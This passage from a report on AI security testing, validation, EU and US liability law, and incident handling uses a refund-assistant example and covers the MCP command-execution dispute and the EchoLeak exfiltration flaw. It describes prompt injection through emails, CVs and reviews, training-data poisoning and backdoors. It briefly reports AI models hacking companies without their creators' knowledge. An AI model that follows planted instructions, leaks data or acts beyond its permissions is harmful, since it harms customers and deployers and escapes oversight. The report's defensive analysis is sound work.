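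Who pays for a test matters most when the payer can also suppress the result. Suppose attacks on an assistant truly succeed 5% of the time, which gives it about a 5% chance of passing the 59-email test by luck. If the software firm could commission ten such tests and show customers only the best, it would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one pass to show, even if every testing firm did its work perfectly. The shop can guard against this by hiring the testers itself, or by requiring the software firm to disclose every test it has commissioned, including any it stopped early.

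The contract should also settle who may see the findings. The software firm can fairly ask for time to make repairs before anyone publishes a working attack. But the contract should let the shop show the report to its insurer, and let the testing firm warn the model company about any weakness in the model, since that weakness may affect thousands of other products.

For the shop, a paid outside firm is probably the best of the four, after the software firm's own staff have attacked the product. A public institute would do more good testing the language model, since that would benefit every product built on it. An accredited body is worth paying for when a customer or the law requires a certificate.

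### Effective challenge in banks

Bank staff have long checked models that their colleagues built. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another US bank regulator, issued guidance on model risk, numbered SR 11-7 by the Federal Reserve. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning that objective, informed people should analyse a model critically, identify its limitations and bring about changes. The regulators said this depended on incentives, competence and influence.

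A validator is likely to get a flaw fixed only if she has a reason to look for it, the skill to find it and the power to delay the launch. For example, a separate validation team at a bank might find that splitting the amounts gets 30 of 200 fraudulent transfers past the bank's fraud-detection model. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model by June has a reason to describe this as a minor limitation. One who knows statistics but has never studied fraud may not think of splitting the amounts at all. And if the head of payments can launch the model without answering the validator's report, her work will not protect anyone.

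On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. Banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old text, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and now bases it on expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made.

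The regulators have loosened the idea in other ways. They now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank organises its risk management, though they still mention conflicts of interest, such as conflicting incentives for model developers and validators. This has some merit, since a separate department can be independent and still validate models badly. But an outsider can check an organisation chart far more easily than the rigour of a review, so the change makes it harder to see whether a bank's validators are free to object.

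The guidance is also not binding. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for not following it, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, though the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of both. The guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional fraud detector but would not cover a refund assistant like the shop's, even if a bank ran it. It would not cover simple fixed rules such as the €50 limit either, because the regulators' definition of a model excludes them, so a bank that validated only what fits the definition would miss some of its most important controls.

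The advice on bought models still suits the shop fairly well. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but expects the bank to understand the model's design and performance, have someone validate it and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank has to start earlier, it should warn the people concerned and consider limiting the model's use. The shop could likewise launch with a €20 limit until the testing firm has finished.

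Influence over the launch decision is the part the shop could most easily forget. It may hire a skilled and independent firm, receive a report of six successful attacks, and still launch the next morning because the Christmas season has begun. The contract with the software firm could prevent this by giving the assistant access to the payment system only when it has met the pass mark, or when the shop's owner has signed a statement accepting the named flaws.

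### Assessment against ETSI's standard

A customer may also want evidence that the software firm follows ETSI's security standard for AI. ETSI was still developing a companion specification for assessing this, TS 104 216, in January 2026, according to the UK public-sector news service Wired-Gov. It could take a similar form to ETSI's older method for assessing internet-connected consumer devices, which sets test cases and criteria for each required or recommended provision, according to StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *ETSI TS 103 701 V 0.0.5*.

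If TS 104 216 takes the same form, an assessor would go through the AI standard one provision at a time. To check the requirement that System Operators test a system before deploying it, the assessor might ask the shop for a dated test report and confirm that it describes the system now in use. To check the requirement to limit permissions, the assessor might compare the assistant's access to the payment system with a list of what it needs.

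This would give the shop's customers some assurance that nobody had skipped a step. It would be much weaker evidence that the assistant could resist an attack, because ETSI did not set a required level of resistance. An assessor could find nothing wrong with a test report even if the testers had used only an old list of attacks. For the assessment to provide stronger evidence of resistance, its criteria would have to require testers to explain how they adapted their attacks to the defence, and the assessor would need enough skill to judge the explanation.

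### What a validator can answer for

The testing firm can reasonably be held responsible for how it tests and how openly it reports the results. It is at fault if it promised adaptive attacks but ran a fixed list, left eight successful attacks out of the report, or failed to mention that the software firm refused to show it the logs. A testing firm that accepts a narrow contract should state the limits on the first page of its report, where the shop's owner will see them. It should turn down work so narrow that any summary would mislead.

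The testing firm is not responsible for what the shop does later. If the shop adds gift vouchers in November without telling anyone, the March test of the payment limit does not cover them. The firm also cannot promise that nobody will invent a better attack, or that it will find a backdoor whose trigger it had no way to guess. It should know the techniques that were public when it did the work. A buyer who wants more than this needs a guarantee against loss from an insurer, who would want to know the refund limit before quoting a price.

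## Legal duties and liability

The shop's responsibility table binds its suppliers only if their contracts refer to it. Legislation adds duties that apply even if no contract mentions them. After a serious attack, a court may have to decide who pays. The strictest European rules do not cover the refund assistant, but they do cover other systems with the same weakness.

### Which systems count as high-risk

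The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. Most of the Act's requirements on resistance to attack apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the areas in that annex.

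The annex does not list complaint handling for an online shop. The bank's fraud detector is not high-risk either, because the entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The CV-scoring system that David C described is high-risk, since it helps an employer choose whom to interview. A candidate can hide an instruction in a CV just as a fraudster can hide one in a complaint, but the Act requires only the CV system to withstand this attack.

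Because the high-risk classification depends partly on the purpose a provider states, a provider might try to avoid it with careful wording. Draft guidelines published by the European Commission in May 2026 leave less room for this. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the same documents suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

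The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026) |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III, such as CV scoring | 2 December 2027 |
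| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

These dates are fixed, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. Under a transitional rule, if a vendor sells its CV-scoring system to private employers before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover the system only if its design changes significantly after that date. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the system more secure.

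### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider has to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

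- poisoning of the training data
- tampering with pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The article does not name prompt injection, but its list is not exhaustive, and the hidden sentence in a CV is an input designed to make the model err. A vendor might object that the candidate was authorised to submit a CV. The better reading is probably that the candidate had no authority to change how the system scores it, but a court could disagree.

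The required level of resistance is harder to work out. High-risk systems have to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but "resilient" against attackers. Taken literally, the duty concerning attackers is stricter, and no current language model could meet it. The law's next sentence softens this duty by requiring solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a summary without legal force, says much the same. The provider therefore has to decide how much resistance is enough and be ready to defend that decision to a regulator. ETSI's standard makes the organisation that runs the system responsible for most of this justification.

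Better measurements would help, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant measures of performance, though that provision does not mention cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers study robustness as limiting unwanted changes in a model's output in real use, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But the Act deals with accidental errors and attacks in separate paragraphs, so it is unclear whether the Commission's task includes a benchmark for evasion attacks.

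### Deployers, and how they become providers

Under Article 16, the provider must ensure that a high-risk system meets these requirements. Article 26 gives the deployer lighter duties. An employer that uses the CV-scoring system must follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep any logs under the employer's control for at least six months. If the employer has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

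Article 26 does not require the employer to test the system against attacks, whereas ETSI requires System Operators to test before deployment. The provider can, however, add to the employer's work through the instructions. If the instructions require someone to read every CV that scores above 90, the employer has to arrange it. This is sensible when the deployer can do the work. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that American software vendors have sometimes passed risk management on to their users, which works badly when the users have no practical control over the risk.

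Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the shop starts using the refund assistant to decide which customers may pay in instalments. Annex III lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use, so once the high-risk rules apply, the shop will have to ensure that the assistant complies with Article 15, even though it cannot read the code.

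The amended article then requires the original provider to supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The software firm could put such a sentence in its standard terms, and the shop would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to information under this rule.

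The provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a model, tool or other component must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. If the CV vendor had downloaded the backdoored adapter described earlier under an open-source licence, the law would not have required a written agreement with its author.

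### Self-assessment and the missing standard

The provider also carries out most of the validation. Article 43 lets providers of nearly all Annex III systems, including those for recruitment and credit, assess their own products. No outside assessor (a "notified body") is involved, though a regulator can later demand the evidence. For medical devices and other regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product.

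The rule for biometric systems is different and depends on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider that fully applies such standards to a biometric system may choose between self-assessment and outside assessment by a notified body. If no harmonised standard or official substitute exists, the provider must use a notified body. The arrival of a standard could therefore reduce outside checking of biometric systems.

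The draft standard prEN 18282 would cover Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late standards as one reason for the postponement, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explained in July that the new dates would give the standards committee time to publish. ETSI's voluntary standard does not substitute for prEN 18282 because it lacks the same legal effect.

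A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A vendor that retrains its CV scorer every month could therefore rely on a single assessment, as long as it had described the retraining in advance. There would still be a security reason to test again, because each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data.

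### What the model company owes

The model company has duties even if no one uses its model in a high-risk system. It must give documentation to companies that build on the model, so the software firm is entitled to some information about the model's capabilities and limits.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, which might cause harm on a very large scale ("systemic risk"). Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, reduce these risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it requires providers to consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Providers also have to test models in combination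 with tools, and outside evaluators play a large part.

This is more demanding than anything the Act requires of the software firm, but refund fraud is too small to count as a systemic risk. A model company could therefore spend months testing whether attackers can get help with a weapon and never test whether an email can trigger a payment. The two kinds of testing use overlapping skills and methods, so the refund assistant may still benefit from the weapons testing. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that a model company cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects its model to particular tools.

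### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, whatever its level of risk. The manufacturer has to assess the product's security risks, check third-party components, and sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It then has to handle new vulnerabilities during a support period, normally at least five years, and supply free security updates. If it learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability, it has to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The regulation set the reporting duties to start on 11 September 2026 and most of the others on 11 December 2027.

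These rules do not fit prompt injection well, because it is a known weakness that no update removes. The requirement on known vulnerabilities depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, so the software firm's best course is to record the weakness, limit what the assistant can do and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Act mainly covers products rather than online services, so it may not cover the refund assistant. If the shop only logs in to the software firm's website, the Act probably does not cover the assistant. If the firm supplies a plug-in that the shop installs in its email system, the plug-in is a product, and any of the firm's servers that it needs to work are part of that product.

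For high-risk AI systems, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council added this link in July 2026 to make an existing rule easier to see. They explained that it applies only to requirements covered by the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, so a vendor that had checked only its passwords and encryption could not claim to have dealt with poisoning.

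### The new Product Liability Directive

None of these rules directly provides compensation to a person injured by an attack. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It explicitly includes software and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The directive's introduction gives the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

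Suppose the software firm lets the assistant read product reviews so that it can answer questions about the shop's goods. An attacker plants an instruction in a review, and the assistant tells a customer it is safe to block the vent of a gas heater. She does so and suffers carbon monoxide poisoning. If the assistant is defective, she can claim full compensation from the software firm, which can't recover any of it from an attacker who can't be found. If the language model is a defective component, she can also claim from the model company, and either company may have to pay the whole amount.

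She still has to show that the assistant was defective, and a successful attack does not prove that. The court asks whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, taking safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account. It must presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for her and she shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, so good test records put it in a stronger position than if it had never tested.

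A manufacturer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence may apply to a completely new kind of attack, but it should fail for ordinary prompt injection, which has been public knowledge for years.

The directive would not help the shop recover stolen refunds. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, or property and data used only for professional purposes.

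### Negligence and product liability in the United States

In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) examined liability under US law by imagining a consumer drone that causes damage after an adversarial example fools its image recognition. If even the best available systems make some errors that an attacker can exploit, it is unclear whether the manufacturer was negligent in using one, and courts had no accepted practice to compare its conduct with. The manufacturer might also have taken a model from academic researchers, converted it to other software and run it on a commercial cloud, which would make it hard to establish which part failed. Courts had also generally not held software vendors liable under product liability law for attacks on ordinary software.

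Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that results from the failure. A court can hold a company liable even when an attacker committed a crime, if the crime was a foreseeable result of the company's carelessness. A company whose system reads emails from strangers can easily foresee that one might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

The lack of accepted practice is less of a problem for claimants than it was in 2018, because they can now cite NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's guides and ETSI's standard. These would help show that a company was careless if it never tested its system with a hostile email, but not that a 5% attack success rate was too high, since none of them sets an acceptable rate.

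In product liability cases over a design, courts in many states ask whether the company could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. This test suits prompt injection cases fairly well because the injured person can argue that giving the model a more limited tool or requiring a human check would have prevented the harm, without having to explain what went wrong inside the model.

Whether an AI application is a "product" is less settled. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed only where they concerned the app's design. The case followed a teenager's suicide and involved no attacker, and the parties later settled. The ruling suggests that such claims can survive an early challenge, but it did not address attacked systems.

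If the shop were American, the "economic loss rule" in most states would also prevent it from using negligence or product liability law to recover purely financial losses, so it would have to rely on its contracts.

The attacker is also liable, but can be held to account only if identified. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, could plausibly cover some poisoning and evasion attacks, and that a company's terms of service might strengthen such a case. The Supreme Court weakened the argument about terms of service in 2021, when it read the law more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. Siva Kumar and colleagues also doubted that copyright would stop someone from using a model's answers to copy it, because the copy is unlikely to reproduce the original code. Terms of service can forbid such copying, but they bind only the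 people who accepted them.

Cases in which the AI system itself breaks in have received much more attention in 2026. McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, reports growing calls to hold AI companies legally responsible after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others hacked companies without their creators' knowledge. The victim in such a case may have had no dealings with the AI's developer. Intent or knowledge is also hard to prove, whereas a fraudster who plants an instruction plainly intends to steal. A ruling that a developer must control its own agents would not settle whether the software firm should have expected a hostile email. According to McCabe, courts have not yet fully tested how existing laws apply to AI.

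### American audit rules

Several American rules already require audits or disclosures that seem relevant. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and protect unreleased model weights, but it does not require an independent audit. Its threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far more harm than the refund assistant could cause.

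California's privacy regulations will require annual cybersecurity audits from businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk, with the first reports due in April 2028. The auditor can be a sufficiently independent employee. The regulations list conventional measures such as access control, encryption and penetration testing. An auditor could reasonably send hostile emails as part of a penetration test, but could also test only the network. New York City requires yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but a CV scorer could pass one and still follow instructions that any candidate hid in white text.

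### The refund assistant before and after an attack

| Company | Main legal duties before an attack | Who might sue it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Document the model for the software firm; if the model poses systemic risk, test and protect it | The software firm under their contract; an injured person, if the model was a defective component |
| Software firm | Keep its contract with the shop; protect customers' data; meet the Cyber Resilience Act if it supplies a product | The shop under their contract; an injured person, as manufacturer |
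| Shop | Protect customers' data; support its staff's understanding of AI | Customers whose data leaked or who lost money through the assistant's statements |
| Testing firm | Do the promised tests with professional care | The shop, if the report was careless or misleading |

The assistant must also tell customers that it is an AI system, and the provider is responsible for ensuring this. Data Protection Report takes the view that an organisation with a chatbot under its own brand is a provider. If the shop puts its own brand on the assistant, it should therefore assume that it has this duty.

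Suppose the white-text email costs the shop €40,000. The thief owes the money but may have used a false name. The model company has no contract with the shop, and European legal systems often make it difficult to recover a purely financial loss from a stranger. The shop could still claim against the software firm and perhaps the testing firm, but those claims depend mainly on what the firms promised.

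If the attacker instead obtains customers' addresses, the shop is in a weaker position. It is answerable to those customers under European data protection law because it decides why and how to use their data. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful hack does not prove that an organisation's security was inadequate. But the organisation must prove that its security was appropriate, and cannot escape liability merely because a third party carried out the attack. The software firm could also be liable if it broke its own duties. A signed responsibility table and a dated test report would be useful evidence for both companies.

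### What contracts can and cannot shift

A warranty is a promise that something is true or will work. The software firm should not warrant that the assistant resists prompt injection, because no one can keep that promise. It can warrant that its code will hold refunds once a customer's monthly total passes €50, whatever the model requests. A court could check from the logs whether the code did so, without judging how good the language model was.

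An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's loss. Suppliers usually limit it, often to one year's fees. If the shop pays €300 a month, a one-year limit would be €3,600, and the shop would bear the remaining €36,400 of a €40,000 theft. A higher limit helps only if the software firm has the money or insurance to pay. The software firm might want the same protection from the model company, but a small customer rarely has the power to change a large supplier's standard terms.

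Audit rights allow the shop to inspect logs, settings and test results, or to send in its own testers. They are easy to grant before anything goes wrong, and without them the shop may have to sue to find out what happened. These rights are of little use if the software firm kept no record of which email led to which refund. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues urged developers to build systems that investigators could examine after an attack.

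None of these terms reduces what an injured person can claim, because the Product Liability Directive forbids a manufacturer to exclude or limit its liability to that person by contract. The woman poisoned by the gas heater could therefore recover from the software firm even if its terms made the shop responsible for everything the assistant wrote. The companies can then settle the cost between themselves. The directive also allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree not to reclaim such compensation from that company.

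Contracts cannot remove most duties under the AI Act either. The Act lets companies divide the duties by contract when one merely puts its name on another's high-risk system, but not when one substantially modifies such a system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

### Who should pay

Under strict liability, a company pays even if it took reasonable care. Supporters point out that an injured customer cannot inspect the model's weights or the suppliers' emails, while the companies can, and that the companies can spread the cost over all their sales. Strict liability would also give them a reason to improve their defences beyond the current standard. One objection is that a company would pay for crimes it could not entirely prevent. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a defect, so the software firm does not have to compensate its users for every attack.

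The objection is stronger for losses between businesses. Suppose the software firm had to reimburse 1,000 shops for every stolen refund. By the earlier estimates, a shop with a €200 limit loses an average of €100 a month, while one with a €20,000 limit loses €10,000. If ten shops chose the higher limit, the average loss would be €199 a month, so the 990 careful shops would pay almost twice what they lose themselves unless the firm charged according to the limit. Strict liability makes more sense for injured customers, who did not choose any of the settings.

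Under a negligence rule, a company can avoid liability by taking sensible precautions, and a court can consider what each party could have done. The rule suits the shop and its suppliers because their precautions differ and each can be careless independently. Its weakness is that carelessness is hard and expensive to prove. Most of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had taken no precautions against adversarial attacks, but an outsider would have struggled to discover that without the companies' records. A company might also follow a published standard exactly but ignore an obvious danger that the standard omits. Courts can allow for that by treating compliance as evidence of care instead of a complete defence.

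Making the deployer liable is simple. Customers know the shop, not its suppliers, and the shop chose to let software issue refunds. The shop can often prevent the loss at the lowest cost, but it cannot find a backdoor or judge the model's training. If only the shop were liable, the model company would have little reason to do either. Gardhouse and colleagues emphasise how much more model companies know than the businesses downstream.

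The shop could pay its customers first and then recover the money from whichever supplier failed in its duty. That would keep customers out of a dispute between four companies, but it would be fair to the shop only if its contracts let it recover a substantial part of what it paid. A shop that could recover no more than €3,600 and had no right to see the logs would bear most of the cost of other companies' mistakes.

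## Handling successful attacks and disputes over whose flaw it is

Contracts and courts can settle who pays for an attack, but only after somebody has stopped it and worked out what happened. Suppose the software firm adds gift vouchers to the refund tool. A few weeks later, the shop's accountant finds that five customers each received a €180 voucher for goods they never returned. Each customer's email contained a hidden instruction. The €900 loss is well above the €400 a month at which the companies must review their loss estimate.

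| Step | Who leads | Who holds the evidence | Who has the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the attack | Shop | Shop: emails and payment records | Shop, over its own limits; software firm, over the product |
| Reproduce it | Software firm | Software firm: completed forms and tool calls; model company: the model version | Shop, over the use of its customers' emails |
| Find which layer failed | Software firm, or the testing firm if the others disagree | All three companies | Whoever the contract names |
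| Tell the other parties | Each company tells its suppliers and customers | Software firm: list of affected customers | Each company, within its legal deadlines |
| Fix the fault | Whoever is accountable for the failed control | That company | That company |
| Retest | Testing firm | Testing firm: results | Shop, over restoring payments |
| Revise the responsibility table | Shop and software firm | Both | Both |

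The shop can contain the attack on its own by setting the assistant's payout limit to zero in its payment system and having staff issue refunds by hand. The software firm has a harder decision, because its other customers use the same code and may want to keep their vouchers. The model company could suspend the software firm's account, but that would also stop assistants that nobody had attacked. All three should copy their logs before changing anything else, because a hasty repair can erase the record of what went wrong.

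An attack on a language model may not work the second time. One that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so 20 failed attempts to reproduce it are a poor reason to close the report. The software firm also needs the model version that was running when the attack succeeded, and should ask the model company to keep that version available.

The investigators find the failed layer by following one email through each control. Here the quarantined model put a false reason on the form, an error the design allowed for. The voucher took the customer's monthly total past €50, so the code should have held it for approval, but the code counted only card refunds. The shop's €200 limit worked. The urgent fault is therefore in the software firm's code, even though the attack began by fooling the model.

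The software firm should warn its other customers the same day and send the planted text privately to the model company, which may be able to use it in training. Once the software firm corrects the code, the testing firm repeats the five emails, tries new ones against every payment method and checks that honest customers still get their refunds. The responsibility table already required a check whenever the tools changed, but nobody told the testing firm about the vouchers. The revised table should bar the software firm from releasing a new payment method until the testing firm approves it.

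All of this assumes that the companies agree something is broken. In a 2026 dispute over a widely used standard, they did not.

### The Model Context Protocol dispute

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, created by Anthropic, for connecting AI models to tools and data. A program called a server provides each tool, and the AI application connects to it as a client. With one type of connection, called stdio, the client starts the server by running a command on its own computer. A setting specifies the command.

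OX Security, which sells software security products, found applications in which outsiders could change that setting and so run their own commands. In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, the company blamed the official MCP libraries, which run whatever command they receive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* dates the report to 15 April. OX had run commands on six live services and made more than 30 private reports to the affected projects.

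This is a conventional software weakness, and programmers have long known the danger of running untrusted text as a command. Most of the attacks OX describes don't depend on fooling a model, though the attacks on one group of products, AI coding assistants, used prompt injection.

The headline figures may overstate the exposure, because a downloaded library is exposed only if the application built on it lets an outsider influence the command. Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team checked its own MCP server after reading OX's advisory, said the work was well reported but the finding was narrower than the headline suggested.

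Few of Anthropic's own words on the matter are public. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic telling OX that this was not "a valid security vulnerability", because the user has to approve a change to a file. That reason fits a coding assistant on the user's own computer, but not a website where a stranger can enter the command. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, quotes a broader reply that the design represents "a secure default". The rest comes from OX, which says Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", declined to change the protocol and said that checking the input was the developer's job. ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and emphasise that developers are responsible for securing their code.

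Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly states that the official libraries do not protect a client from a malicious server it has started, or the server from a malicious client. Whoever runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation. This answers only part of OX's complaint, because in many of its cases neither program was malicious and the application passed on a command from an outsider.

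Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives client builders more specific duties. A client that offers one-click installation of a local server must show the user the exact command, warn that it could be dangerous and wait for approval. It should also run the command in a sandbox. Some clients were already running commands without asking before these rules were written, according to *MCP client security requirements for local server*, which proposed such rules. Approval helps only when the person approving owns the computer, because on a public website the person who sees the warning may be the attacker.

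### What the other projects did

Because the libraries were not changed, each project had to decide for itself how to respond. OX Security's list of ten numbered vulnerabilities showed three as patched and six as only reported. The remaining project, Upsonic, had added a warning. According to OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the maintainers of LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, took 66 days to directly acknowledge a report.

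Others rejected the reports. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups their reasons into three:

- The product exists to let users run code.
- The project only passes messages along, so the developers who use it are liable for their own security.
- The code runs in a sandbox, out of reach of other users' data.

The first is reasonable if only the computer's owners can run code. OX concedes the third, but points out that attackers could still use the sandbox for free computing power. The vendor would bear most of that loss itself, so it can fairly decide how much to spend on preventing it. The second reason matters most for dividing responsibility, because LangChain, whose software connects applications to MCP, gave much the same answer as Anthropic. flyingpenguin quotes LangChain as saying that the application's author is responsible for checking untrusted input. So if an author relied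 on both companies' libraries, neither would have checked the input.

### Fixing it once or fixing it everywhere

OX suggested that Anthropic require developers either to list permitted commands in advance or to set a flag accepting the danger before a program could run arbitrary commands. It argued that such a change would instantly protect every downstream project. ITPro quotes OX's researchers as saying that "developers are not security engineers" and that nobody can expect tens of thousands of them to find the problem independently.

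OX has the stronger economic argument, because the maintainers of a shared library can write a check once, while its users would have to write it thousands of times between them. The slowest users would also leave their customers exposed. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, also supports OX's position. Its developers knew about the risk and allowed only certain commands, but OX got past the restriction in one step.

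But Flowise's failure also counts against part of OX's proposal. The restriction failed because some of the permitted programs could run other programs. If Anthropic had put a similar list of program names in the official libraries, everyone using them would have had the same gap. A list that suited every user would have to include general-purpose programs, since MCP exists to start tools that its designers have never seen. Only the application builder knows that its product needs one particular server, started in a certain way. The builder can hard-code that command so that users can't choose another.

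"Instantly" is also too strong, because a new version of a library protects a project only after the project installs it, and a stricter default could break applications that rely on the old behaviour. The flag would have made the danger visible while the builder could still act on it, which a paragraph in a security policy may not do. It would not have stopped an attack on a builder who set it without thinking.

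Anthropic was right that a library cannot determine which commands are legitimate, but Anthropic could still have chosen a safer default. Responsibility for the disputed control should have been divided. The protocol's maintainers could answer for what happens when a builder has specified nothing, the builder for the list of permitted commands, and the deployer for the sandbox. At least one downstream project has written its own safer default. A proposed change to mcpc, a command-line MCP client, skips local commands when the client connects to every server in a settings file, unless the user asks for them.

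A major revision of MCP in July 2026 made authentication stricter. It also "places greater responsibility on developers and platform operators", according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the internet company Akamai. Kale (2026), writing as someone who builds such systems, describes the same shift in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*. If they are right, builders will have to check more themselves.

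A different flaw shows how repetitive that work can be. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a researcher's account of five organisations that each fixed the same mistake in their own MCP servers. The mistake could let an outsider make a server send requests to addresses it should not reach. MCP's guidance on a similar problem in clients advises builders not to write their own address checks, because attackers know tricks that home-made checks miss. A shared component would suit this task, since most applications should not reach addresses inside a private network, whatever their purpose.

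### EchoLeak and the central fix

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing an instruction for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could read the email and send confidential material to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything.

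Aim had reported the flaw to Microsoft that January, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft did not know of any attacks that had harmed them.

Microsoft could fix the flaw centrally because it ran the application, controlled how Copilot fetched emails and displayed answers, and accepted that the behaviour was a flaw. No customer had a legitimate use for sending confidential documents to strangers, so the repair was unlikely to break anything. None of this applied fully to MCP, where thousands of companies ran their own copies and many of them needed to start local programs. But a central fix makes customers depend on how quickly the vendor acts. For about four months, companies using Copilot could not have known about the problem, and they had no simple way to check the repair afterwards. The fix also closed only one route, leaving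 Copilot vulnerable to other forms of prompt injection.

### What disclosure and reward programmes accept

A company's rules for security reports influence whether a researcher reports a flaw to it. Many large companies pay for reports, and they usually treat prompt injection as a security flaw only when it harms someone other than the person typing.

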